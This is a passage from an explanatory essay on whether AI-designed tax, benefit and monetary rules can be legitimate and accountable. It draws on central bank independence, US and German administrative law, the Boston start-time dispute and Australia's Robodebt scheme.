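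The district had consulted widely before the vote. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes 17 community meetings and other outreach that reached about 10,000 people. But people discussed the goals without a clear account of what the changes would do to each student's schedule, and families had no chance to experiment with the model. A city councillor's office later compiled a spreadsheet of the change at each school, which the district could have offered before the vote. The protest succeeded in 16 days, probably in part because families knew who could change the plan.

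The old schedule stayed, along with its racial gap and early starts for teenagers, so the outcome was not simply a victory for the public over a bad algorithm. GBH describes the parents at one meeting as mostly white, while Black and Latino children were already more likely to start early. Protests give the most influence to people with the time and confidence to take part. A fairer review would have sought out families who stood to gain from the plan, or who already had the early starts that others were protesting, and asked whether a third schedule could help both them and the protesters.

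### Does opacity make power illegitimate?

Boston's officials had lawful authority and stated goals. Philosophers disagree about a harder case, in which a government rules through a system that nobody can properly explain. Lazar thinks such power is illegitimate unless the stakes are overwhelming, for roughly these reasons:

1. Good results don't by themselves justify power over other people. Whoever holds it must also use it within proper limits and have the right to it.
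2. In a democracy that right comes from authorization by the people.
3. People can't authorize power, limit it or withdraw it unless they can find out how it is being used and by whom.
4. So those who hold power must be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

Lazar supports the third step with a story about a town that secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. A stranger who is one of the constables orders you to pick up some litter, but neither of you can prove the appointment. Lazar argues that the order gives you no reason to obey, because a person has authority only if someone can verify it. A government that adopted a tax without recording who chose the objective would be in a similar position.

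On this view, the government owes explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individual taxpayer. It doesn't have to explain each taxpayer's bill, so long as it can explain the system when citizens ask. This standard suits a learned rule better than European law does. It also helps prevent gaming, because a government could show sensitive details of an audit formula to elected representatives without publishing them.

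Pamuk objects that Lazar's standards are too legalistic and that the A-level algorithm met them. The objection seems only partly fair, because Lazar treats legitimate procedure as one requirement among several, so a rule can satisfy it and still be unjust. Lazar also wants officials to disclose the value judgments in a system's design so that citizens can object to them. Pamuk differs from Lazar in leaving the standards of judgment to political argument, including partisan argument.

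Volkov (2025) poses a more radical challenge in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, which disputes John Danaher's argument that rule by algorithms ("algocracy") is illegitimate because it is opaque. Volkov replies that opacity undermines legitimacy when it leads to the violation of particular duties and rights, but isn't wrong in itself. For example, a minister who refuses to give reasons wrongs citizens because ministers have a duty to give them. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so their opacity can't violate them. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a different argument, not that algocracy is legitimate.

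Volkov's argument doesn't apply to most AI-designed rules, because people still enact them. A legislature that passes a tax owes citizens an explanation whether it got the rates from economists or from a neural network. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) defines legitimacy as a relation between those who decide and those subject to their power, which also puts the focus on the people who use the software. Volkov's argument matters more if a legislature enacts the network itself and lets it set taxes every year. Even then, the legislators chose to hand over that power and can be asked to defend their choice.

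Part of Lazar's case doesn't depend on the decision-maker having duties. Lazar describes someone who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to do well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a community that follows tax rules it can't understand governs itself less, whatever the moral status of the system that produced them. To answer this, a defender of opaque rules would have to argue that self-government matters less than its results, or that citizens can govern themselves well enough by choosing the objective and watching what happens.

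### Public authorship and a second look

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes three ways law could lead people to accept AI-backed rules as rightful. Consequential rules should come from institutions that the public already recognizes as entitled to make them, such as legislatures. Governments should publish the rules in plain language, with the reasons for them and a log of every change. People who object should get a credible review, with short published deadlines, reviewers who have guaranteed access to the system, and remedies that can correct both the result and the rule.

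The last part would connect individual complaints to the rule behind them. Abiri suggests a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any amendments that followed, along with a right to petition for a change and a duty to respond. Under such a system, a thousand similar Robodebt appeals would have counted together as evidence against income averaging.

Abiri warns that procedures for explaining and contesting rules can become theatre, with consultations that change nothing and appeals that nobody wins. Treating public acceptance as the test of legitimacy is also a problem. Abiri cites survey research from China in which people saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had an orderly legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Such acceptance doesn't show that the government has a right to censor.

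In Boston, a recognized body adopted the plan and officials gave reasons for it. But families weren't told clearly before the vote how the plan would affect them, and they had no way to get it reconsidered except by protesting. A review body could have done this. Impartial reviewers would be hard to find for start times that affect most of a city, and harder to find for a national tax, but the body wouldn't need to choose the schedule. It could check the officials' reasons against the record of the search, publish who gains and who loses, and require the people who adopted the rule to answer the main objections in public.

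## Central bank independence as a precedent for delegation

In most rich democracies, a committee of unelected experts sets the central bank's interest rate, which affects mortgage payments, returns on savings and the number of people in work. Elected governments gave these committees their power, many of them in the 1980s and 1990s, and passed laws that limit their own ability to interfere. If this kind of delegation is legitimate, delegating similar powers to an AI policy designer might be too. That depends on why governments delegated interest rate decisions, and whether the same reasons apply to taxes, or to software that sets interest rates.

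### Why governments give up interest rates

The usual explanation for central bank independence is that a government in control of interest rates can't keep a promise of low inflation. Schnabel (2026), who sits on the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), recalled in a speech that many central banks in the 1960s and 1970s put growth and low unemployment first, and that inflation then rose sharply across countries. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983, showed that this can happen even if the government is competent and wants what the public wants.

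A simple version of their model starts with the effect of surprise inflation on output:

x = b × (π − πᵉ)

π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people and produce more. x is the percentage by which output exceeds its natural level, which is what the economy produces when inflation matches expectations. b measures how strongly output responds to unexpected inflation.

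The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = π² + λ × (x − k)²

The government wants zero inflation and output k percent above the natural level, perhaps because taxes keep employment lower than people want. It puts a weight of λ on output. Suppose that λ is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 4, and that the government promises zero inflation.

| What happens | Inflation | Extra output | Loss |
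|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 1.33% | 1.33% | 5.3 |
| People expect the government to break it | 2% | 0% | 12 |

Once workers have agreed their wages, the government does best by choosing π = λb(k − x), so it breaks its promise. But workers can predict this. If they expect inflation of 1.33%, the government's best choice rises to 1.78%, and if they expect that, it rises again. The process stops at 2%, where a further surprise would do more harm than good by the government's own measure. Expectations are then correct, so x is zero and inflation is λbk = 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2%. The country has inflation but no extra output, and would have been better off if the government had been unable to break its promise.

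In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested giving the decision to someone who cares less about output, relative to inflation, than the public does. If this central banker's λ is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4%. The drawback is that this banker does less to protect output in a crisis. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 3% after wages are agreed. A banker with the public's λ of 0.5 would let inflation rise by one extra point, which limits the fall in output to 2%. Rogoff's banker would allow only about 0.27 points, and output would fall by about 2.7%. Rogoff therefore recommended choosing someone who still gives output some weight.

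In 1995, Carl Walsh proposed a contract that avoids this trade-off. If the banker faces a fixed penalty for each point of inflation (four units of loss in this example), the bias disappears and the response to shocks stays the same. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), doubted that there was a bias to correct, because in his experience central bankers don't try to push output above its natural level, which makes k zero. On this view, independence still helps if politicians have a k above zero, because it stops them from setting interest rates.

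### Goals, instruments and the duty to answer

In 1994 Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank has goal independence if it chooses its own aims. It has instrument independence if it can freely set the interest rate to pursue its aims, even if someone else chose them.

The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The finance minister sets the target, currently 2% inflation, and the Bank's nine-member committee votes on the interest rate. The ECB has more freedom. The EU treaties make price stability its main objective, and the bank itself defined this as 2% inflation. Congress told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed chose its own 2% inflation target in 2012, and Congress has never specified how much unemployment is worth accepting to reach it.

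In return for their independence, central bankers must answer for their decisions. The Bank of England publishes how each member voted, and its governor must write to the finance minister to explain why inflation has missed the target by more than one percentage point. The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year, and the ECB's president appears before the European Parliament every quarter. The legislature is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can ask questions and pass judgment.

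The power to impose consequences on central bankers is deliberately weak, because officials who could lose their jobs over an unpopular rise in interest rates would be no better than the government at keeping a promise of low inflation. Laws give central bankers long terms and restrict their removal, although some governments keep a statutory power to overrule the bank itself. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve eight years and can't be reappointed, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them.

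### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to remove one before August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook. Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. He accused Cook of making false statements on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed's board. Cook denied fraud and sued.

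In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four on 29 June to let Cook stay in office while the lawsuit continued. The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons and that "cause" sets a "substantial threshold". Whether a president has cause depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A governor is also entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, which Cook had not had. The majority argued that without such limits, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with this in mind.

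On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. Sherman's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) explains that the reasoning extends to other independent agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is the only exception so far. The majority justified the exception by the Fed's resemblance to two national banks that early Congresses had protected from presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

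Prosecutors had meanwhile been investigating the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, over testimony about a building renovation. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rejects Subpoenas of Fed in Powell Case; DOJ to Appeal* (2026) reports that a judge rejected their subpoenas in March and found an "improper motive" of retaliation over policy. Prosecutors closed the investigation on 24 April and later dropped a planned appeal (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). In May the Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, by 54 votes to 45 (American Banker, *Kevin Warsh sworn in as Federal Reserve Chair*). The Fed still raised interest rates in September.

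Trump can try again to remove Cook after giving her proper notice and a chance to respond. On 9 October he set up a "committee of inquiry" made up of his top economic adviser and two of his appointees or nominees (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Cook's lawyers refused to take part on 17 November, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*). The hearing was scheduled for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*). In early December Cook was still in office, and no court had decided whether Trump has cause to remove her.

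The legal protection has held so far, but by a single vote, and it depended on an official who was willing to spend more than a year in court.

### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation since the 1950s, and that their economies grew no more slowly. Legal independence seems to matter less in developing countries, where Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that it did not predict inflation. They also found that developing countries that frequently replaced their central bank governors tended to have higher inflation.

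These correlations may not show that independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where banks and savers strongly oppose inflation, they push for both an independent central bank and low inflation, so the two appear together even if neither causes the other. British consumer price inflation fell from over 7% in 1991 to under 3% in 1996, before the Bank of England gained its independence in 1997. In a 2010 study of more than 100 countries, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found no general relationship between independence and inflation.

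Evidence from particular events is somewhat more convincing. When the British government announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates, the future inflation implied by bond prices fell by about half a percentage point. The law had not yet changed, so investors were apparently reacting to the promise. Thomas Drechsel used records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials to estimate the effects of political pressure, such as Richard Nixon's before the 1972 election. He estimates that pressure to lower interest rates raised prices strongly and persistently without raising output, much as the inflation-bias model predicts. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021 and pressed for low interest rates, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

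Independent central banks can still fail badly. In 2022, inflation reached about 9% in the United States and over 10% in the euro area. Heavy political pressure on a central bank probably makes inflation worse, but there is much weaker evidence that a more protective law will lower inflation in a country without such pressure.

### When delegation is justified

Even if independence works, its results don't show that governments may hand over any power they use badly. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to say which powers they may hand over in *Unelected Power* (2018). A legislature should delegate to an independent agency, in Tucker's view, only under roughly these conditions:

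- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor progress towards it.
- The public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable.
- Elected politicians would find it hard to stick to the goal themselves.
- The agency's tools are known to work, and experts outside the agency can judge how well it uses them.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or about society's values.

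Tucker also requires the law that sets up the agency to define the agency's purpose and powers, specify who decides and how, make the agency publish the principles it works by, open its work to political and public scrutiny, and settle in advance what happens in an emergency. Tucker prefers committees to powerful individuals.

A central bank that only moves a short-term interest rate towards an inflation target comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. After the 2008 financial crisis, short-term rates fell almost to zero, and central banks began buying huge amounts of government and corporate bonds. This pushed up the prices of assets, most of which belong to richer people. In 2012 the Bank of England estimated that its purchases had added about £600 billion to household wealth, when 5% of households held 40% of financial assets outside pensions.

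The Bank's economists replied in 2018 that the purchases and low interest rates had also saved jobs, and that the overall effect on inequality was small. Peter Dietsch, François Claveau and Clément Fontan argue in *Do Central Banks Serve the People?* (2018) that central banks should take the effect on inequality into account when they choose between policies. A policy can help nearly everyone and still be less fair than an alternative the bank never considered.

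Jens van 't Klooster objects that the usual case for delegation doesn't cover decisions such as the ECB's large bond purchases. EU governments agreed the bank's mandate in 1992 and didn't foresee it buying trillions of euros of bonds. Nik de Boer and van 't Klooster call this an authorization gap, because the bank makes political choices that no legislature has approved. When the ECB buys corporate bonds, for instance, it has to decide whose, and its price stability mandate doesn't determine the choice. If it buys in proportion to the existing market, it buys a lot of debt from companies with high carbon emissions. If it favours cleaner companies, as it began to do in 2022, it is making environmental policy.

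Dietsch and colleagues also criticize the narrowness of central banks' expertise. Central banks employ many of the economists who study monetary policy, and they fund or publish much of the research. This weakens the outside scrutiny that Tucker's fourth condition relies on. People with the same training may also fail to notice that a technical question involves a choice about who gains.

### Interest rates by formula

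Economists proposed automatic monetary rules long before AI could search for them. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate and said a computer could do the Fed's job. Governments that tried to control money growth around 1980 mostly gave up because the link between money and spending proved unstable.

The best-known formula is one that John Taylor published in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × x

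With inflation at 4% and output 1% above its natural level, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 7.5%. In 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Fed publish its own rule and explain how it differed from Taylor's. The bill never became law.

In a 2021 Bundesbank discussion paper, Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer used reinforcement learning to search for better formulas for setting interest rates in a simulated US economy based on data from 1987 to 2007. Their rules did better than Taylor's and better than the rates the Fed had chosen. But they assumed that the economy would respond to interest rates in the same way under a new rule. Part of the lesson of the inflation-bias model is that this assumption may not hold, because people's expectations depend on the rule.

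Central banks already use AI to prepare decisions. Euronews (2026) reports that four ECB economists disclosed in April that a machine-learning model had helped to prepare interest-rate decisions since the end of 2022. The model draws on about 60 indicators, including inflation expectations and cost pressures, but the Governing Council still makes the decisions. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, uses an AI tool to check how people will perceive his speeches, but not to write them, according to The Star's *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025). In *AI and the euro area economy*, Philip Lane of the ECB's Executive Board writes that AI can strengthen central banks' analysis, alongside its wider effects on productivity.

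None of these officials proposes letting AI set interest rates, and Piero Cipollone, also on the ECB's Executive Board, explicitly rejects the idea. According to Vanderhulst's summary of his speech in *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy*, Cipollone said that judgment, responsibility and decisions should stay with people.

### How far the precedent extends to AI

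The case for central bank independence applies unevenly to an AI tax designer and an AI monetary rule. If a government gave them similar independence, the tax designer would set income-tax rates each year, and the monetary rule would set the short-term interest rate.

| Condition | AI tax designer | AI monetary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Settled goal | No | Mostly, if the law sets an inflation target |
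| Commitment problem | Mainly for taxes on wealth and investment | Yes |
| Measurable results | Only in part | Yes, after a delay |
| Limited distributional choice | No | Mostly, until it has to buy assets |
| Someone to question and dismiss | Only if the law names a person | Only if the law names a person |

Central banks have a settled goal, since few people want high inflation and arguments about whether the target should be 2% or 3% are fairly mild. With taxes, people disagree about the goal itself. The welfare weights compared earlier led to top rates between 35% and 72%, and elections are often fought over much smaller differences.

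A parliament could try to copy the British arrangement by setting the goal and leaving the instrument to the AI designer. For example, it could give top earners half weight and let the designer set the top tax rate. If new data then raised the designer's estimate of the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.5, the top rate under Saez's formula would fall from 57% to 40%, assuming the same distribution of incomes as before. Parliament would not have voted on the change, although voters care about the rate at least as much as about the weight. Instrument independence is easier to accept for interest rates, because people mostly judge those by what happens to prices and jobs.

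Taxes on investment have a commitment problem. A government can promise low taxes on factories, but once companies have built them, it's tempted to raise the tax. Companies expect this and build fewer. Kydland and Prescott used an investment tax credit as an example in their 1977 article. But if a new government raises tax rates on ordinary wages after winning an election on that promise, it is doing what voters asked, not breaking a commitment, and an independent designer would prevent it from doing so.

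The commitment that makes a promise credible has to come from a law that makes editing an AI system's objective slow and public. Using a machine isn't enough, because a finance minister who can edit the objective the day after people sign their wage contracts is in the same position as the government in the model. Software can help a little, because outsiders could compare the actual rate with the one the published program produces and would notice any departure at once.

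**Measurable results.** Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so anyone can check whether a central bank is meeting its target, although a change in interest rates may take a year or two to have its full effect. Social welfare has no such official statistic, because its value depends on how much weight each person's wellbeing is given. Production and inequality are easier to measure, but nobody can observe what they would have been if the tax had not changed. Effects on schooling or career choice could take decades to appear. An AI that designs bad taxes might therefore stay in use for a long time.

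**Limited distributional choice.** Setting an income tax means deciding who pays, so a designer that sets one can't avoid the choices that Tucker reserves for elected politicians. Critics of bond purchases object to the distributional side effects of monetary policy, and their argument is stronger when distribution is the policy's purpose. A much narrower delegation might avoid this objection. Since 1985, US income-tax bracket thresholds have risen automatically with inflation. Congress chose the rates, and the formula stops inflation from pushing people into higher brackets. An AI system could take over adjustments like this one without deciding whose gains matter more.

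An AI monetary rule does better while it only moves a short-term rate. Once that rate reaches zero, somebody has to decide whether to buy bonds and whose bonds to buy. The law could return control to people at that point, which is roughly what Tucker means by settling emergencies in advance. A learned rule is also least reliable in a crisis, because it has few earlier ones to learn from.

Congress can summon the Fed chair to testify, and voters can watch the chair answer. Software can't be questioned or dismissed in this way, so the law would have to name a person who runs the system, answers for its decisions, and has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, legislators might hear an official blame the software and a developer blame its objective, with no one present who had chosen either.

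The fight over Cook also shows why that person would need some protection. Software has an advantage over a human governor because it can't be accused of mortgage fraud or worry about its next job, but a president who wants lower interest rates could put the same pressure on whoever maintains its objective and selects its data. After *Slaughter*, the head of a new US tax agency would probably have no protection from dismissal, because the Court's exception for the Fed rests on the history of central banking. The president could therefore be free to fire the director of an AI tax designer that was nominally independent.

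### What an AI rule might do better

The Fed's mandate leaves λ to its officials, and each of them may have a different value in mind. An AI searching for a monetary rule needs a specific value before it can start. If Congress wanted such a rule, it could choose λ itself, in public, which would answer part of the complaint about vague mandates. It could also write Walsh's penalty, which is proportional to inflation, directly into the AI's objective, whereas a contract that imposes this penalty on a human official is hard to write and harder to enforce. But Congress might prefer to stay vague, in which case a programmer would choose λ.

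Senators could also test an AI rule before adopting it, by running it on the data officials had during the 1973 oil crisis and comparing its choices with theirs. With a human nominee, they can only ask what the nominee would have done. The test is seriously limited because it has to simulate how the public would have reacted to decisions that were never made. It would still expose absurd choices, such as cutting interest rates during runaway inflation.

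After a decision, officials can rerun the same program with one fact changed. Suppose the rule raises the interest rate by half a point in June, and a legislator suspects that it ignored unemployment. Officials could rerun June's decision with unemployment one point higher and see whether the rate changes. They can't rerun a committee's decision this way, and although members can say what they would have decided, memory is unreliable and they have reasons to look consistent. The Fed releases full transcripts of its meetings only after about five years, and even those record what members said, which may differ from their actual reasons.

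Replay works only if the agency has kept the exact version of the program, its settings and the data from that day, since statistical offices later revise figures for output and employment. A language model may also give different answers on different runs unless the agency controls the randomness. If outsiders can run the current version too, traders will know each decision as soon as the data come out. The Star reports that investment banks have already built language models to search central bankers' speeches for hints about the next decision. A predictable rule would reduce their advantage, but it would also give them a reason to manipulate any input they could influence, such as the price of a thinly traded bond.

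Shared software could bring back the problem of narrow expertise in another form. A committee of nine economists with similar training will still disagree sometimes, and the Bank of England publishes the dissenting votes. If several central banks relied on the same model, they might all make the same mistake at the same time, without dissenting votes to serve as a warning. Each bank could reduce this risk by running rival models and publishing their recommendations alongside the one it followed.

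## Who answers in law for an AI-designed rule

When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it is publicly known which committee made the decision. An AI-designed benefit would involve more people and organisations, many of them unknown to the public. Suppose a legislature tells a ministry to create a weekly payment that "reduces child poverty" within a fixed budget. The ministry's procurement office hires a contractor, whose modeller builds a simulator and uses an AI company's language model to search for a payment schedule. The minister adopts the resulting schedule, and a benefits agency pays the money.

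The modeller has to express "reduces child poverty" as a number, and picks the official poverty rate, which counts children in households below a poverty line. Suppose the line is $400 a week. With $200 a week, the government can lift ten one-child families on $380 up to the line, or one family on $200. The AI policy designer therefore produces a rule that pays $20 a week to families on $380 and nothing to families on $200. A mother on $200 wants to know who decided that her family would get nothing.

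### The chain of responsibility

| Who | What they control | What they can be asked to justify | How they might answer the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The aim, the budget and the limits of the ministry's power | Leaving "child poverty" undefined | We told the ministry to help poor children |
| Ministry | Whether to adopt the schedule | Adopting one that leaves out the poorest | The poverty rate fell, as the law required |
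| Procurement office | The contract, including access to code and records | Buying a system the ministry can't inspect | The contractor met the specification |
| Model developer | The language model's training and built-in limits | The model's known faults | Our customer chose the task |
| Modeller | The objective, the simulator and the rule class | Counting poor children and ignoring how poor they are | We used the government's own statistic |
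| Operator | Payments and corrections in individual cases | Mistakes in applying the schedule | We paid what the schedule says |

All of these answers could be true. The modeller made the decision that hurt the mother, but only the minister had the authority to make it, and the minister may never have noticed there was a decision to make.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call arrangements in which responsibility is lost in this way "ethics sinks". They argue that these arrangements result from how people design the technology and the institution around it, and that AI does not make them inevitable. In the example, a contract clause requiring the minister to sign the objective before the search began would have closed most of the gap. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would instead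 treat some AI systems as a "fourth societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. They don't mean that software is a person, but calling it an actor could give everyone in the table one more party to blame.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, describes an amputee who lost hours of care because the patient had no "foot problems". During a lawsuit, the algorithm's designer discovered that a software vendor had installed a version that didn't account for diabetes. No single party could have explained the cuts, because state officials had the authority, the designer understood the method and the vendor had the code.

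Procurement can make such gaps permanent. The Center for Progressive Reform also points to SweetREX, a US government tool for finding regulations to cut, which runs mainly on Google's Gemini. Officials are unlikely to know exactly how Google trained Gemini, but an agency that changes a regulation must still account for the change.

### Five legal tests

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to US administrative law (the law on what agencies may do and how) for tests that limit delegation to AI. Caputo is writing about rules for AI itself, but the same tests fit the child benefit if Congress is the legislature and a federal department is the ministry.

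Congress has to give the department an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to reduce child poverty within a budget would almost certainly be enough. The Supreme Court has accepted an instruction to regulate in the "public interest", and it has not struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935. Congress can therefore leave open whether to lift as many children as possible over the poverty line or to help the poorest first, but somebody has to decide before the AI policy designer can start.

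Courts look for explicit authority on major questions, those of great economic or political significance. In 2023 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt, partly because Congress had not clearly authorized anything so large. A modest child benefit would probably pass this test, but a department would need much clearer authority to replace most of the welfare system. The test concerns the size of the decision and not the tool used to make it, so Congress could authorize a huge reform without knowing that AI would design it. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI should show who wins and who loses under each option, and leave all value-laden tradeoffs to democratic institutions. Choosing between the families on $380 and those on $200 is such a tradeoff.

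The next step is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes its proposed rule, takes written comments and responds to the significant ones. If the department published only the schedule, people could object to the amounts but not to the decision to count heads. A federal appeals court held in 1977 that an agency should have disclosed the scientific data behind a rule on smoked fish. By the same logic, the department should disclose its simulator and objective. In Arkansas, the notice of the new home-care rule didn't mention the algorithm, so the state's courts blocked the rule.

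The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 provides this protection by requiring notice and comment, but it exempts rules about benefits unless another statute says otherwise. The US health department had followed the procedure voluntarily since 1971, but withdrew that commitment in 2025. Congress would be wise to write a comment requirement into the law that creates the child benefit.

The department must also give its true reasons when it makes the rule. Courts uphold a rule only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, and its lawyers can't supply better ones later. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the official reason appeared contrived. Suppose the department said it paid nothing to the poorest families in order to encourage work. If the search had used only the number of children below the poverty line, the stated reason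 would be false and the rule would be vulnerable in court.

Finally, a court reviews the record. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. The mother's lawyer could similarly argue that the department never considered measuring how far families fall below the line. A post on Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, suggests that judges should be stricter when AI does substantive work than when it summarizes documents, and should sometimes reject its use.

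Judges can't do much of this with an ordinary file of memos. Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" that records what each AI system is for, how well it performed in tests, what has changed since and which officials can authorize changes. It would also list what the vendor refuses to disclose and why. If independent auditors had verified the system, courts would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, but challengers could still point to specific flaws. For the child benefit, such an audit might show that the search worked perfectly, since it found the schedule with the fewest poor children.

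If the mother wins, the court has to choose a remedy. Setting the schedule aside could stop payments to families who did nothing wrong, so a judge might leave it in force while the department reconsiders. If the department then considers the depth of poverty, gives honest reasons for preferring the headcount and adopts the same schedule again, she will probably lose a second challenge. A court can use these tests to make the department choose openly, but it leaves the choice to the political process.

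### Germany's two chains

German law requires public power to trace back to the people through both a statute and the officials who use it, which is stricter in some ways than US law. When parliament lets a minister make regulations, Germany's constitution requires the statute to specify their content, purpose and scope. A statute that specified only a goal, such as "reduces child poverty", would be harder to defend in Germany than in the United States.

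The minister holds office through parliament, but neither the language model nor the contractor's modeller holds a public office. The minister's signature formally makes up for this, but it does so in substance only if the minister understood the objective and could realistically have refused the result.

German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise public power, but Engel explains that this needs explicit justification, such as the body's superior expertise. An AI company could claim superior expertise in training models, but that doesn't qualify it to decide which poor families get priority. Engel also worries that legislative power will move to private firms, nearly all of them American or Chinese, as lawmakers rely more on their models.

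### Can automation fit existing law?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning can fit fairly comfortably within US legal doctrine. Officials who use an algorithm must give it a precise objective, which makes them be more specific than the law requires. Courts distrust delegation to private parties because those parties might act in their own interest, but an algorithm has no business interests. Due process depends partly on the risk of error, which good software may reduce. Agencies can disclose the objective and the test results even when they can't explain every prediction.

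Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power because agency staff have expertise, can exercise judgment and can respond to new circumstances. If the staff hand decisions to software they don't understand, the reasons for trusting them disappear. Calo and Citron still want agencies to use automation where it adds to what officials can do.

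The child benefit case suggests that Coglianese and Lehr are right about precision but that precision isn't enough, because the objective was exact but nobody in the department had chosen it. Their argument is much stronger when officials write the objective themselves and have the expertise to defend it. Calo and Citron want agencies to keep that expertise.

### Robodebt

Responsibility can disappear even when the formula is simple enough to work out on paper. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015, and the government took more than four years to concede that its method was unlawful.

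The welfare department compared the earnings people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the system averaged the year's income across its fortnights, although the law based each payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight. In the earlier example of someone who earned $26,000 before going on benefits for six months, averaging wrongly assigns earnings of $1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, the calculated entitlement is $400 too low each fortnight. The department then demands $5,200 that the person doesn't owe.

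The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government gave up the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation and legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging would probably require a change in the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme, but the department did not appeal and kept sending demands. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't easily find out about them.

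A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the cabinet had approved the scheme on the false understanding that no new law was needed. It also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the findings.

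The consequences for individual officials were mild and slow. In 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still in the public service faced penalties such as fines and demotions, but two former department heads had already left. The national anti-corruption commission initially declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, and reversed that decision only in February 2025.

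The key legal advice on Robodebt was already in government files, and the scheme used no opaque neural network, so better records would not have been enough. Someone outside the department needed to see the advice and have the power to stop the scheme.

### Governments that draft rules with AI

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to use AI to draft new laws and suggest amendments to existing ones. Officials expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Their announcement of a system is weaker evidence than an identified law written by AI would be. Under the country's constitution, the cabinet still prepares federal laws, an advisory council discusses them, the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them and the president signs them. Citizens can't vote those rulers or the president out, so a human signature does little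 to make AI-drafted laws answerable to the public.

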